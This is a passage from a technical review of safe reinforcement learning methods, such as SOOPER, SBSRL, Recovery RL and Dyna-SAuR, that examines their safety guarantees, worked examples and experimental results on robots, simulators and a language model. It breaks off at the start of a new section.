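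For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same prediction, and measured the agent's uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differed. Networks with random initial weights can't be used to judge safety, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. At the race car's 60 steps per second, that would be 56 minutes of unprotected driving. After this phase, ActSafe broke the constraint far less than CPO, LAMBDA and a version of SafeDreamer in three Safety Gym tasks, though it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In versions of these tasks without rewards to guide the robot towards its goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that skipped the exploratory stage.

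### SOOPER and the switching rule

An agent that ignores reward may perform very badly until it moves to the next stage. Wendl and colleagues avoid this in SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) by letting the safe baseline policy take over mid-episode. The agent can then try a policy that it could not certify as a whole, provided the baseline can still finish the episode within the budget.

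To check this, the agent needs a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's future cost. Searching for the worst plausible model at every step would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses the average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

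$Q_c$ estimates the cost of taking action $a$ once and following the baseline $\hat\pi$ from then on. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the true cost with high probability. However, the proof can require an impractically large $\lambda$. With $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta=2$, a noise level of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step, the required $\lambda$ is about 5,900, so even an uncertainty of 0.001 would add 5.9 to the cost of a step. In a test on the cart and pole, raising $\lambda$ made the agent satisfy the constraint more reliably but reduced its reward.

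At step $t$, the agent carries out its own action only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Otherwise the baseline acts. Suppose the budget $d$ is 1, the accumulated cost is 0.3 and $\gamma^t=0.9$. If $Q_c=0.6$, the estimated total is $0.3+0.9\times0.6=0.84$, and the agent continues. If $Q_c=0.9$, the total is $0.3+0.9\times0.9=1.11$, and the baseline takes over.

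The baseline takes over in time because the agent checks each action before taking it. When the agent accepted the previous action, it had already established that the baseline could take over next and keep the expected total below the budget. Bastani's shield uses the same logic, but it requires exact dynamics and rules out every unsafe state, whereas SOOPER works with learned dynamics and limits only the expected total.

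### Learning to do without the baseline

An agent does not learn to behave differently just because a safety rule overrides it. SOOPER therefore trains its policy on imagined episodes that end wherever the baseline would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. Suppose one imagined route earns 4 before a takeover and the baseline is estimated to earn 3 more, while another route earns 9 without a takeover. The first route totals 7, so the agent learns to prefer the second. This training problem needs no separate constraint, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

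In tests with the cart and pole and a simulated race car, the baseline took over less often as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings from the agent's imagined practice, the agent had no signal that the baseline would step in, so it continued to incur high costs.

The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions, so it explores while it works on the task. In the cart task, a small bonus left the agent with too few safe policies to choose from, and a large one made it spend too much time exploring.

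Wendl and colleagues proved that regret against the best safe policy grows over $N$ episodes no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

apart from constants. $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The proof splits the regret into the reward the agent loses because it has not yet found the best policy for its imagined episodes, and the reward it loses because the baseline takes over when the best policy would have been safe. Both losses shrink as the model improves.

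For a common kernel and a pendulum with two state variables and one action, $\Gamma$ grows roughly as $(\ln N)^4$, which makes the regret bound about $(\ln N)^{14}\sqrt N$. If $\Gamma$ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would cut the guaranteed average regret to a tenth. With this growth, the guaranteed average regret falls below 1 only after about $10^{60}$ episodes, ignoring constant factors. The theorem shows that SOOPER eventually learns the best safe policy, but the experiments are a much better guide to how long it takes.

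### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Five of the experiments tested whether SOOPER could start from a policy trained under the wrong physics. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot and a humanoid walk, steering a point robot between obstacles, and driving a race car. The simulators used to train the starting policies had different motor strengths, friction or body dimensions, and the car simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. Wendl and colleagues made the starting policies cautious by raising the cost wherever randomly varied simulators disagreed about the next state.

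Each method started from the same baseline and ran with five random seeds. The researchers estimated costs from 128 episodes at a time and recorded the highest estimate from training. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks. In each task it also improved on the baseline at least as much as any other method that stayed within the budget. It remained safe when random disturbances shifted each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the proof assumes a different kind of noise.

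In another test, the baseline came from 2 million logged steps of a Safety Gym navigation task. SOOPER again satisfied the constraint and outperformed its competitors. Any assessment of its sample efficiency should include those 2 million steps, because CPO used 1 to 3 million steps for its entire training in the eight tasks described earlier.

A baseline can also help the agent find reward. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in the navigation task, which made it harder to find. SOOPER learned quickly with a baseline trained on the larger goal. An agent that started from the same policy but whose only response to danger was to brake stayed safe and learned more slowly. Agents that learned their policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on.

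In the hardware test, the remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The baseline came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward, and average cost stayed within the budget throughout. SOOPER also learned safely when it started from a baseline trained on 25,000 logged steps of real driving. The simulator was still necessary, because it had produced the policy that drove the car to collect the data.

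### SBSRL checks every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues argue that penalties for uncertainty make an agent too cautious and that exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws $M$ complete dynamics models at random from a Gaussian process. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is at least a small margin below the budget in every model. If three models predict costs of 3, 4.2 and 6 and the budget is 5, SBSRL rejects the policy even though the average prediction is 4.4. As data accumulate, SBSRL adjusts each model to stay within the calibrated range.

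The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the real dynamics everywhere. For this to happen with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n_s(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

models, where $n_s$ is the number of state variables, $B$ is the limit on the RKHS norm, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $B=2$, $\phi(\zeta)=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, two state variables require about 66,000 models and four require about 1.5 billion.

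A larger $\zeta$ requires fewer models but a wider safety margin. With 100-step episodes, costs of up to 1 per step, two state variables and a noise level of 0.1, $\zeta$ must be less than 0.000007 to keep the margin below 1. At that precision, $\phi(\zeta)$ could be far above 3, and the number of models required would be correspondingly greater.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in the experiments with Gaussian processes and five neural networks in the others. In the example with two state variables, the formula gives 30 models about a 0.14% chance of including one that is close enough. The true chance may be higher because the formula covers the worst case, but a figure this low means the evidence for safety comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

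SBSRL also handles exploration through a constraint. The agent maximises reward among the safe policies that are expected to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. The constraint has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets this threshold. Once no safe policy meets it, the agent knows them all well enough to stop exploring. On the simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five purely exploratory episodes. The theorem guarantees a near-optimal result only among policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, much as an agent on the ice cannot cross a thin strip to reach safe ice beyond it.

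With neural networks, SBSRL stayed within the budget in five simulated tasks and earned more reward than SOOPER. Each task had 25 runs, five from each of five starting models learned from logged data from a potentially unsafe policy.

The 75-episode race car experiment described earlier also used neural networks. Because of delays in the sensors and motors, the agent had to consider recent measurements and commands as well as current ones, 45 numbers in all. SBSRL stayed within the budget and earned more reward than the policy that had collected the initial data. A version that compared only the networks' average cost estimate with the budget incurred higher costs during training.

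### Recovery-based shielding with Gaussian processes

A budget is too weak when a single unsafe state would be disastrous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The method adapts Bastani's shield to unknown dynamics and requires a backup controller and a set of states that the controller never leaves.

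The shield checks each action much as Bastani's does, but it uses a Gaussian process to predict ellipsoids instead of single states. Each ellipsoid should contain the real state with high probability. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies inside the controller's set. For a risk of one in 10,000 per step, a check based on random sampling would instead need about 46,000 simulations to reach 99% confidence.

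Small risks add up over an episode. With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of only 90%. The shielded agent did better than this in the experiments, staying safe in every test at the end of training on all ten tasks. The table shows four of the tasks, with five seeds per method. Bastani's shield had access to the exact dynamics, without noise or disturbances.

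| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Bastani's shield | CPO | On-policy Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a mountain, return | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 | 73.2 |
| Safe runs | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| Move a cart with a balanced pole, return | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152 | 171 |
| Safe runs | 100% | 100% | 98% | 81.1% |
| Avoid an awkward obstacle, return | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 | 34.2 |
| Safe runs | 100% | 100% | 93.9% | 0% |
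| Hop forward on one leg, return | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 624 |
| Safe runs | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 0% |

The last task shows how much performance depends on the backup controller. The shield rejected the learned policy's action at every step, so the robot collected its 1,000 points for staying upright but never hopped. Goodall attributes this to the small set of states in which the controller is certain to be safe.

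The perfect scores also leave out the start of training, when the model was not yet calibrated and the agent broke the constraint. The proof assumes that the predictions are close to normally distributed, but in the obstacle tasks, statistical tests rejected this assumption for every prediction from the 12th step to the 20th. Goodall considers most of the deviations small and suggests that the approximate sampling in the test may have caused some of them.

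### Log-barrier methods

An agent with a safe starting policy can also stay safe by limiting how far each update changes that policy. Log-barrier methods add a term to the reward that falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the limit:

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\,\ln\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big)$$

The term acts like a fine of $\eta/(d-J_c)$ per unit of cost. In the earlier example, the wheeled robot had a budget of 5 steps of contact and earned $3c-0.1c^2$ for $c$ steps. With $\eta=1$, the fine is 0.2 when the robot avoids all contact, 1 at four steps and 10 at 4.9 steps. The Lagrangian fine started at zero and rose only after the robot exceeded the budget, whereas this one rises as the robot approaches it.

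The best policy under this penalty has 4.52 steps of contact. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.1 raises this to 4.95, but the agent then has to measure a margin of 0.05 accurately. It must also keep its policy updates small, since a large one could jump over the barrier. A common rule limits each update to half of the remaining margin. ActSafe uses a log-barrier method to choose its policies in the camera tasks.

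*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains such a model on people's judgments of its answers. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the constraint requires the answers to reach a minimum average level of harmlessness. In this problem, called SafeX-RLHF, every policy used during training must meet the constraint, including those the algorithm tries only to find a direction for improvement.

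Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, repeats three steps:

1. People judge whether answers from the current model are harmless enough. The algorithm estimates the safety margin from the share of positive judgments and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly in many random directions. People compare the new answers with the old ones for helpfulness and harmlessness, which shows which changes help.
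3. The algorithm updates the model in the best direction, with a step short enough that no constraint loses more than half its estimated margin.

The method cannot begin without a model that already satisfies every constraint by a known margin. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a model that developers have first trained on good example answers.

The researchers tested the algorithm on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, but froze the model and trained only eight added parameters. They simulated the human judgments using scores from other AI models. Over 300 updates and three seeds, the estimated safety margin never fell below 0.025, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A primal-dual method raised helpfulness to 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies broke the constraint.

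Each run used about 157 million simulated judgments, far more than people could provide. In theory, the number needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}+k^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, where $k$ is the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term does not depend on $k$, but even with only eight parameters, the other term is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below 1/32,768. Ordinary training adjusts millions of parameters or more, so meeting the guarantee would take too many judgments to be practical. The guarantee also limits only an average, so a model that satisfies it can still give some harmful answers.

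### Where the safe starting point comes from

All these guarantees depend on a safe start, and much of the experience behind that start falls outside the reported safety results.

| Method | Safe start required by the theory | Preparation in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | A set of safe policies | 200,000 steps without a penalty for harm (camera tasks) |
| SOOPER | A baseline that is safe under every plausible model | Varied simulators, 2 million logged steps, or 25,000 steps of real driving |
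| SBSRL | A prior model with bounded error that certifies some policy | 25,000 steps of real driving, or logs from a potentially unsafe policy |
| Gaussian-process shield | A backup controller and a set of states it never leaves | Equations of motion or a simulator, and some random actions |
| ZO-LBPG | A policy with a known margin | An existing language model |

Goodall's agent, which uses a Gaussian-process shield, does not receive the dynamics, but the experimenters used them to design the controller and compute its safe set. For the hopping robot, they took the necessary equations from the simulator.

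SOOPER's experiments also lack a formal safety certificate for the baseline. Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies that turned out to be safe, but did not prove that the real dynamics were among the models considered. Engineers could test a baseline by running it. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 20 and the measured average is 5 below the budget, they need 44 episodes to show with about 95% confidence that the policy satisfies the constraint. If the average is only 1 below, they need 1,083. On a real machine, though, these tests do harm if the baseline is unsafe.

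### Whether neural ensembles are calibrated

Neural networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions and still be wrong, particularly in situations that the data do not cover. Engineers can check calibration by holding back some data and counting how often the true outcome falls inside the predicted range, then widen the ranges if they are too narrow. But this check shows only how reliable the model is on average in situations like those already recorded. The theory requires the ranges to be right for every state and action at once, including those the agent has never tried.

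Vignola and colleagues state that the guarantees proved for Gaussian processes do not apply to their neural version. Wendl and colleagues found the uncertainty estimates reliable in practice. In a cart-pole test, five networks were enough for SBSRL to stay safe, and larger ensembles kept it further below the limit but slightly reduced its reward.

These results are encouraging but come from few runs. Twenty-five independent runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 11% per run. For five runs on a real car, the upper limit is 45%, even if all five stayed within the budget.

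### The role of resets

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all learn in episodes and need a reset after each one. SBSRL's three repetitions with the race car required about 225 resets. Each reset restores the full budget, so an agent with a budget of 15 may accumulate an expected cost of up to 1,125 over 75 episodes.

SOOPER's switching rule would give little protection in a single long run. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma^t$ is about 0.0066 after 500 steps. In the example with a budget of 1 and an accumulated cost of 0.3, the agent could continue even if $Q_c$ were 100, because the estimated total would be only 0.96. The rule therefore protects much better against harm early in an episode than against harm late in one. Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted costs in their experiments, so their good results do not follow directly from the theorem. They name learning without resets as an open problem,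 as do Vignola and colleagues.

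## Learning to recognise hazards from few failures

Engineers who have no safe policy to start from can often tell when something has gone wrong, such as when a robot hits a wall or falls down the stairs. Several methods start with little more than this failure signal. The agent must work out which earlier states and actions led to the failure so that it can stop before the next one. These methods come closest to working without prior knowledge, but in many of the experiments the agents had already gathered a lot of experience before the failure count began.

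### Safety critics

A failure often becomes unavoidable before it happens. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has stumbled too far to recover but has not yet hit the ground. A detector that reacts only to the impact is too late to help, so the agent has to learn which earlier states lead to it.

A safety critic is a learned function, $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, that estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. For each recorded step, the estimate moves towards

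$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ c+\gamma\,(1-c)\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$$

Here $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. This update is similar to the one used by cost critics in Lagrangian methods, but its factor $1-c$ stops the sum at the first failure, so the estimate never exceeds 1. With $\gamma=1$, the estimate is the probability of ever failing, and a smaller $\gamma$ gives distant failures less weight.

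Suppose the wheeled robot drives from a hall onto a landing and then falls down the stairs. It falls only once, but the agent stores the steps and goes through them repeatedly. With $\gamma=0.9$ and all estimates starting at 0, the risk of driving forward develops like this:

| Pass through the stored steps | Hall | Landing | Stairs (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
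| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After three passes, a single fall has raised the estimate for the hall, where nothing bad happened. That estimate is high only because the policy always drives on from the landing. If the policy turned back there half the time, and turning back were safe, the estimate would be $0.9\times(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0)=0.405$.

To prevent the next fall, the agent blocks every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the robot may drive onto the landing but no further. How early the agent starts blocking also depends on $\gamma$, because the estimated risk $n$ steps before a certain failure is $\gamma^n$. With a threshold of 0.3 and $\gamma=0.5$, the agent blocks only the last step before the failure. With $\gamma=0.9$, it starts blocking 11 steps before, which gives a heavy robot time to brake.

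### Recovery RL

When a shield blocks an action, the agent needs another one to take. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020), an early solution, gives the agent two policies. The task policy is trained to maximise reward, without regard to safety. The recovery policy is trained only to lower the safety critic's estimate, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimate is above the threshold. The agent learns both policies, so the recovery policy is not guaranteed in advance to work, unlike the certified backup controllers in other shields.

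When the recovery policy takes over, the agent stores the outcome under the action the task policy proposed. If the task policy proposes to drive on and the recovery policy reverses, the task policy learns that proposing to drive on there moves the robot backwards. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded in a test where it had to lift one block from among several without toppling any.

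The critic needs examples of failure before it can predict failures, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused some on purpose before learning began. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In the block task, they guided the gripper towards its target and added random noise once it was close enough to knock something over. The dataset for the block task contained 20,000 steps, but the method still did well with 1,000 and got significantly worse only with fewer.

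Recovery RL was run ten times on each of six simulated tasks, and three times on a surgical robot that had to move its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The score was the ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next-best method in simulation and three times higher on the real robot. All the competitors that used a safety critic received the same initial data, so they differed from Recovery RL in how the agent used the critic.

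The score leaves out the deliberate violations. Suppose a robot completes 99 tasks with nine violations, which gives a score of 10. Counting another 200 violations from its initial data would lower the score to less than 0.5. In the block task, the agent did much worse without the deliberate violations, but only somewhat worse if the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning once the task began. Most of what it learned about the hazards therefore came from failures that the score doesn't count. Causing those failures deliberately can still be better than waiting for accidents, since a supervisor can choose a slow speed and a soft obstacle.

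In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the agent had often detected the danger but failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor when the recovery policy takes over. They also found that if $\gamma$ is too high, the critic assigns risk to so many states that it can hardly distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones.

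### Too few failures, or none

A safety critic trained on only a few failures may underestimate the risk of dangers that look different. Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) addressed this with conservative safety critics, which deliberately overestimate risk. Training raises the risk estimates for actions the policy is likely to choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so an untried action that the policy favours gets a higher estimate than the data alone would give it. However, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that safety critics still need data on unsafe transitions before they can estimate risk.

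Lim and his co-authors try to avoid failures altogether. Their agent learns only from a behaviour policy that is assumed to stay in safe states, such as a hand-designed controller with some randomness, or from a dataset without any unsafe states. But then it never learns what a failure looks like, and it may overestimate the reward of an action it has never tried. The method therefore keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy by choosing each action with a probability proportional to

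$$\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy mixed with a little uniform randomness, $Q$ is the estimated future reward and $\lambda$ sets how closely the new policy follows the old one.

Suppose that at the top of the stairs $\tilde\pi_b$ turns left 99% of the time and drives on 1% of the time. The estimated reward is 5 for turning left and 6, wrongly, for driving on. With $\lambda=1$, the new policy drives on 2.7% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, it drives on 99.6% of the time, so a $\lambda$ that is too small removes the protection $\tilde\pi_b$ gives.

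The method learned better policies than the behaviour policy in a 16-cell grid world and reached the best possible performance on a pole-balancing task with discrete actions, over five seeds each. It did poorly when the actions were continuous and the agent had to infer the behaviour policy from a dataset, which Lim and colleagues attribute to errors in the inferred policy. The method avoids failures in training only if a controller or dataset that avoids them already exists, which is much like requiring a safe baseline policy.

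### Dynamic shielding

Dynamic shielding starts with no data at all, and its developers counted every failure from the first episode. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, adapted the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, which a program computes from a safety rule and a finite model. Here the program infers the model, an automaton, from the agent's own runs:

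1. It records each run as a sequence of actions and observations and arranges the runs in a tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a branch.
2. It merges points in the tree that seem to be the same situation. No recorded continuation may contradict the merger, and the two points must share a long enough sequence of matching actions and observations.
3. It works out which actions could break the safety rule in the merged model, and blocks them.
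4. It rebuilds the model and the shield regularly as the agent gathers more runs.

Merging lets the shield block an action in situations where it has never caused a failure. Suppose the wheeled robot enters a room by the north door, turns right and crashes. Later it enters by the south door, and several actions in a row produce the same observations as before. The program may then merge the two situations and block the right turn on the new route, although the robot has never tried it there.

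The standard algorithm for this kind of inference merges two points unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so the algorithm merges situations that are different, and the shield blocks safe actions as a result. Waga and his co-authors added the requirement for a long matching sequence to prevent this. They also let the agent take any action whose outcome is unknown, so that it can keep exploring, but this means the shield cannot prevent the first failure of each kind.

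In seven simulated tasks, each run 30 times, dynamic shielding had fewer failed episodes on average than an agent without a shield in every task. It also had fewer than safe padding, an older method that learns a model without merging situations. In a car race, where failure meant spinning off the road, dynamic shielding had 77% fewer failed episodes than the unshielded agent and 70% fewer than safe padding. In a grid world with a second robot that moved at random, the number fell by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

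The shield's effect on the finished policy varied by task. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%, but in the grid world it fell from 80% to 73%. Waga and colleagues think the shield sometimes generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. Building the shields lengthened a training run by up to two and a half hours.

The experiments used a good deal of prior knowledge about the system, although the paper describes the method as needing none. For the race, the designers reduced each camera image to a few facts, such as whether the car was on the road and which way the road curved. They also required the shield to prevent the car from staying off the road for several steps, because this tends to lead to a spin, so the shield did not have to learn the most important warning sign. The method also assumes that the same actions by the agent and its surroundings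 always have the same result, so the designers removed any randomness that the shield could not observe. A real car with slipping wheels would break this assumption.

### Dyna-SAuR

Dynamic shielding treats unknown actions as safe. Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, treats them as dangerous. It combines a learned dynamics model with a safety filter and repeats four steps:

1. An ensemble of seven neural networks learns to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree too much, the model counts as uncertain.
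2. A filter learns to block dangerous actions, using only imagined runs inside the model. A run counts as failed if it reaches either a failure state or a region where the model is uncertain.
3. The control policy learns behind this filter, partly in the model and partly in 40,000 steps in the environment.
4. The new steps join the data. The model becomes certain about a larger region, so the next filter can allow more.

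The filter earns 1 point for every step before a failure and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ points when the failure occurs. If that happens after $T$ steps, its discounted total is

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the total is −81 if the agent fails after 10 steps, about 0 if it fails after 69 and 99 if it fails after 500. Maximising the total therefore trains the filter to delay failure for as long as possible.

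In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden parts with a flat boundary between them. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. For a cart that balances a pole, the action is a force between −1 (full force to the left) and 1 (full force to the right). The filter sets a direction and a strength $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If the direction is to the right, the cart may use any force of at least $2\rho-1$. With $\rho=0.25$, the limit is −0.5, which forbids only pushes to the left at more than half of full force. With $\rho=0.75$, the cart must push to the right with at least half of full force.

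A filter could avoid failure by forbidding almost everything, so its training includes a penalty on $\rho$. Without the penalty, the filter still worked on the cart task, but the agent earned less reward. Removing the compact description of the boundary did more harm, because the filter then had to learn the boundary's coefficients directly and never became reliable.

Because the filter trains on imagined runs, the agent can avoid a failure without first experiencing it. But this method requires more prior knowledge than one that only needs a signal after each accident. The designers have to define failure in terms of the state, for example as a pole leaning more than 24 degrees, so that the program can recognise it in a prediction. A bump sensor is not enough, because it detects only real collisions.

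The filter is only as reliable as the predictions the networks agree on. Eisele and colleagues checked these predictions on the cart task by comparing the first five models with the simulator in two slices of the state space. Every prediction they tested in the region where the networks agreed had an error below 0.01. The models were also accurate well outside that region, so the filter was more cautious than it needed to be.

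### Dyna-SAuR on CartPole and Walker

The first test was a version of CartPole in which the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without letting the pole lean too far. In the second, a simulated two-legged robot called Walker had to walk while keeping its body's height and lean within limits. Walker has 17 state variables and six motors, far too many for a grid-based reachability calculation. Each method ran with ten random seeds per task.

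The experiments compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods. PPO-Lagrangian is an on-policy method with an adjustable penalty, DH-RL learns a similar filter by trial and error in a simulator, and Infoprop-Dyna learns from an ensemble model but has no safety mechanism. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of them on both tasks, and no more than one failure per seed on CartPole. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most reward on both tasks. Dyna-SAuR earned more than PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL on CartPole, and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker.

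On CartPole, the initial data lay far from the goal. The permitted region had to grow a long way before the cart could get there, and the reward rose gradually as the region grew. On Walker, the robot learned a gait that did not appear in the initial data, but the reward then levelled off. Eisele and his co-authors acknowledge that the method does not expand the region efficiently when there are many state variables. They suggest adding an incentive to collect data at the edge of the region, which the method lacks and the exploration rules of ActSafe and SBSRL provide.

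The failure counts exclude the initial data, which consist of 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. A controller collected these data without any safety constraint, and every second action was random. Four million steps is equivalent to 100 rounds of Dyna-SAuR's own training in the environment. Collecting that many at the control rate of the four-legged robot described earlier would take more than five days of continuous running. Since an episode lasts at most 500 steps, the Walker data must contain at least 8,000 episodes. If only 1% of them ended in a fall, the failure counts would omit at least 80 falls.

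PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL could practise for the same number of steps before failures were counted, so the comparison of later failures is reasonably fair, but it does not show how much harm each method would do on a real machine from the first step. The controllers were also a form of prior knowledge. The one for CartPole came from standard control theory, and the one for Walker was a partly trained reinforcement learning agent. Data from any other policy could replace theirs if it covered enough actions. Walker needs so much data because the filter needs information about the results of half of all possible actions in each state, and six motors allow a great many combinations.

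### Probabilistic option shielding

It is possible to estimate how much a critic's early learning costs by training one critic beforehand and another on the job. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, made this comparison. Their agent chooses between options, which are behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The designers supply a short logic program that calculates whether a single step is safe from sensor readings of the four neighbouring cells. The critic then learns whether the whole option is safe:

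$$\hat P(s,o)\ \leftarrow\ P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big[\beta+(1-\beta)\,\hat P(s',o)\big]$$

Here $\hat P(s,o)$ is the estimated probability of completing option $o$ safely from state $s$, and $\beta$ is the probability that the option ends in the next state $s'$. If an option takes three steps and each has a 90% chance of being safe, the estimate is 0.9 for the last step, 0.81 for the last two and 0.729 for all three. Unlike the safety critic in Recovery RL, this critic does not assume that the first failure ends the run. Ascari and his co-authors consider that assumption unrealistic, because a car that bumps into another can often drive on.

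The agent multiplies its preference for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two options have equal preferences and safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks the dangerous one 10% of the time instead of 50%. The shield makes dangerous choices rarer, but it rules one out only if that choice's estimated safety is zero.

The experiments used a simulated town with two maps and ran ten seeds of 500,000 steps each. During school hours, pedestrians stood on the shortest route to the goal. On the smaller map, the vehicle also had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so braking at the last moment could fail. The table shows how many fewer violations the agent had than agents using other methods.

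| Map and comparison | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Large map, Lagrangian method with options | Almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Small map, Lagrangian method with options | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small map, shield that looks one step ahead | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

In the runs used to tune the Lagrangian method, the chosen settings led to 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the small one. If the main runs were similar, training the critic during the run still left about 130 and 15 violations, respectively. The critic trained beforehand avoided nearly all of these, but it also had to learn about the hazards from experience, so on a real road the violations would just happen earlier. Ascari and colleagues do not report how many violations this earlier training took.

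### What people still have to supply

None of these methods starts with only a failure signal.

| Method | Knowledge supplied | Earlier data | Failures in the earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | A failure detector | 20,000 steps in the block task, with deliberate violations | Not counted |
| Safe-support Q-learning | A controller or dataset that stays in safe states | A safe dataset in some versions | None, by assumption |
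| Dynamic shielding | A safety rule, simplified observations and a deterministic environment | None | None; the count starts with the first episode |
| Dyna-SAuR | A definition of failure that works on predicted states | 30,000 or 4 million steps | Not counted |
| Option shielding, trained beforehand | A one-step safety program, accurate sensors and a set of options | Unshielded or shielded practice | Not reported |
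| Option shielding, trained on the job | The same | None | None; the count starts with the first episode |

The experiments also relied on resets after failures. A physical robot may need repairs before it can be reset, and if the first failure destroys it, only another robot can use what it learned. These methods therefore suit robots that can survive failures, or fleets in which one robot's failure can help the others avoid similar ones.

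How many failures the agent needs depends on how much the hazards have in common. At the ten junctions where a wrong turn only leads to a wall, a robot may need just one bump if the same readable sign marks every wrong corridor. If the wrong corridors have nothing in common, no critic can reduce the average of five bumps. In practice, designers rarely know how many different kinds of hazard exist.

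Rare hazards may also be missing from the initial data. If a hazard appears at random in one step out of 10,000, a dataset of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of not containing it. Dyna-SAuR can still avoid such a hazard if it looks unfamiliar enough to make the networks disagree. But if a patch of ice looks the same as dry floor to the robot's sensors, it won't make the networks disagree, and the filter would let the robot drive onto it.

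## Getting the prior knowledge from data, simulators, related tasks and people

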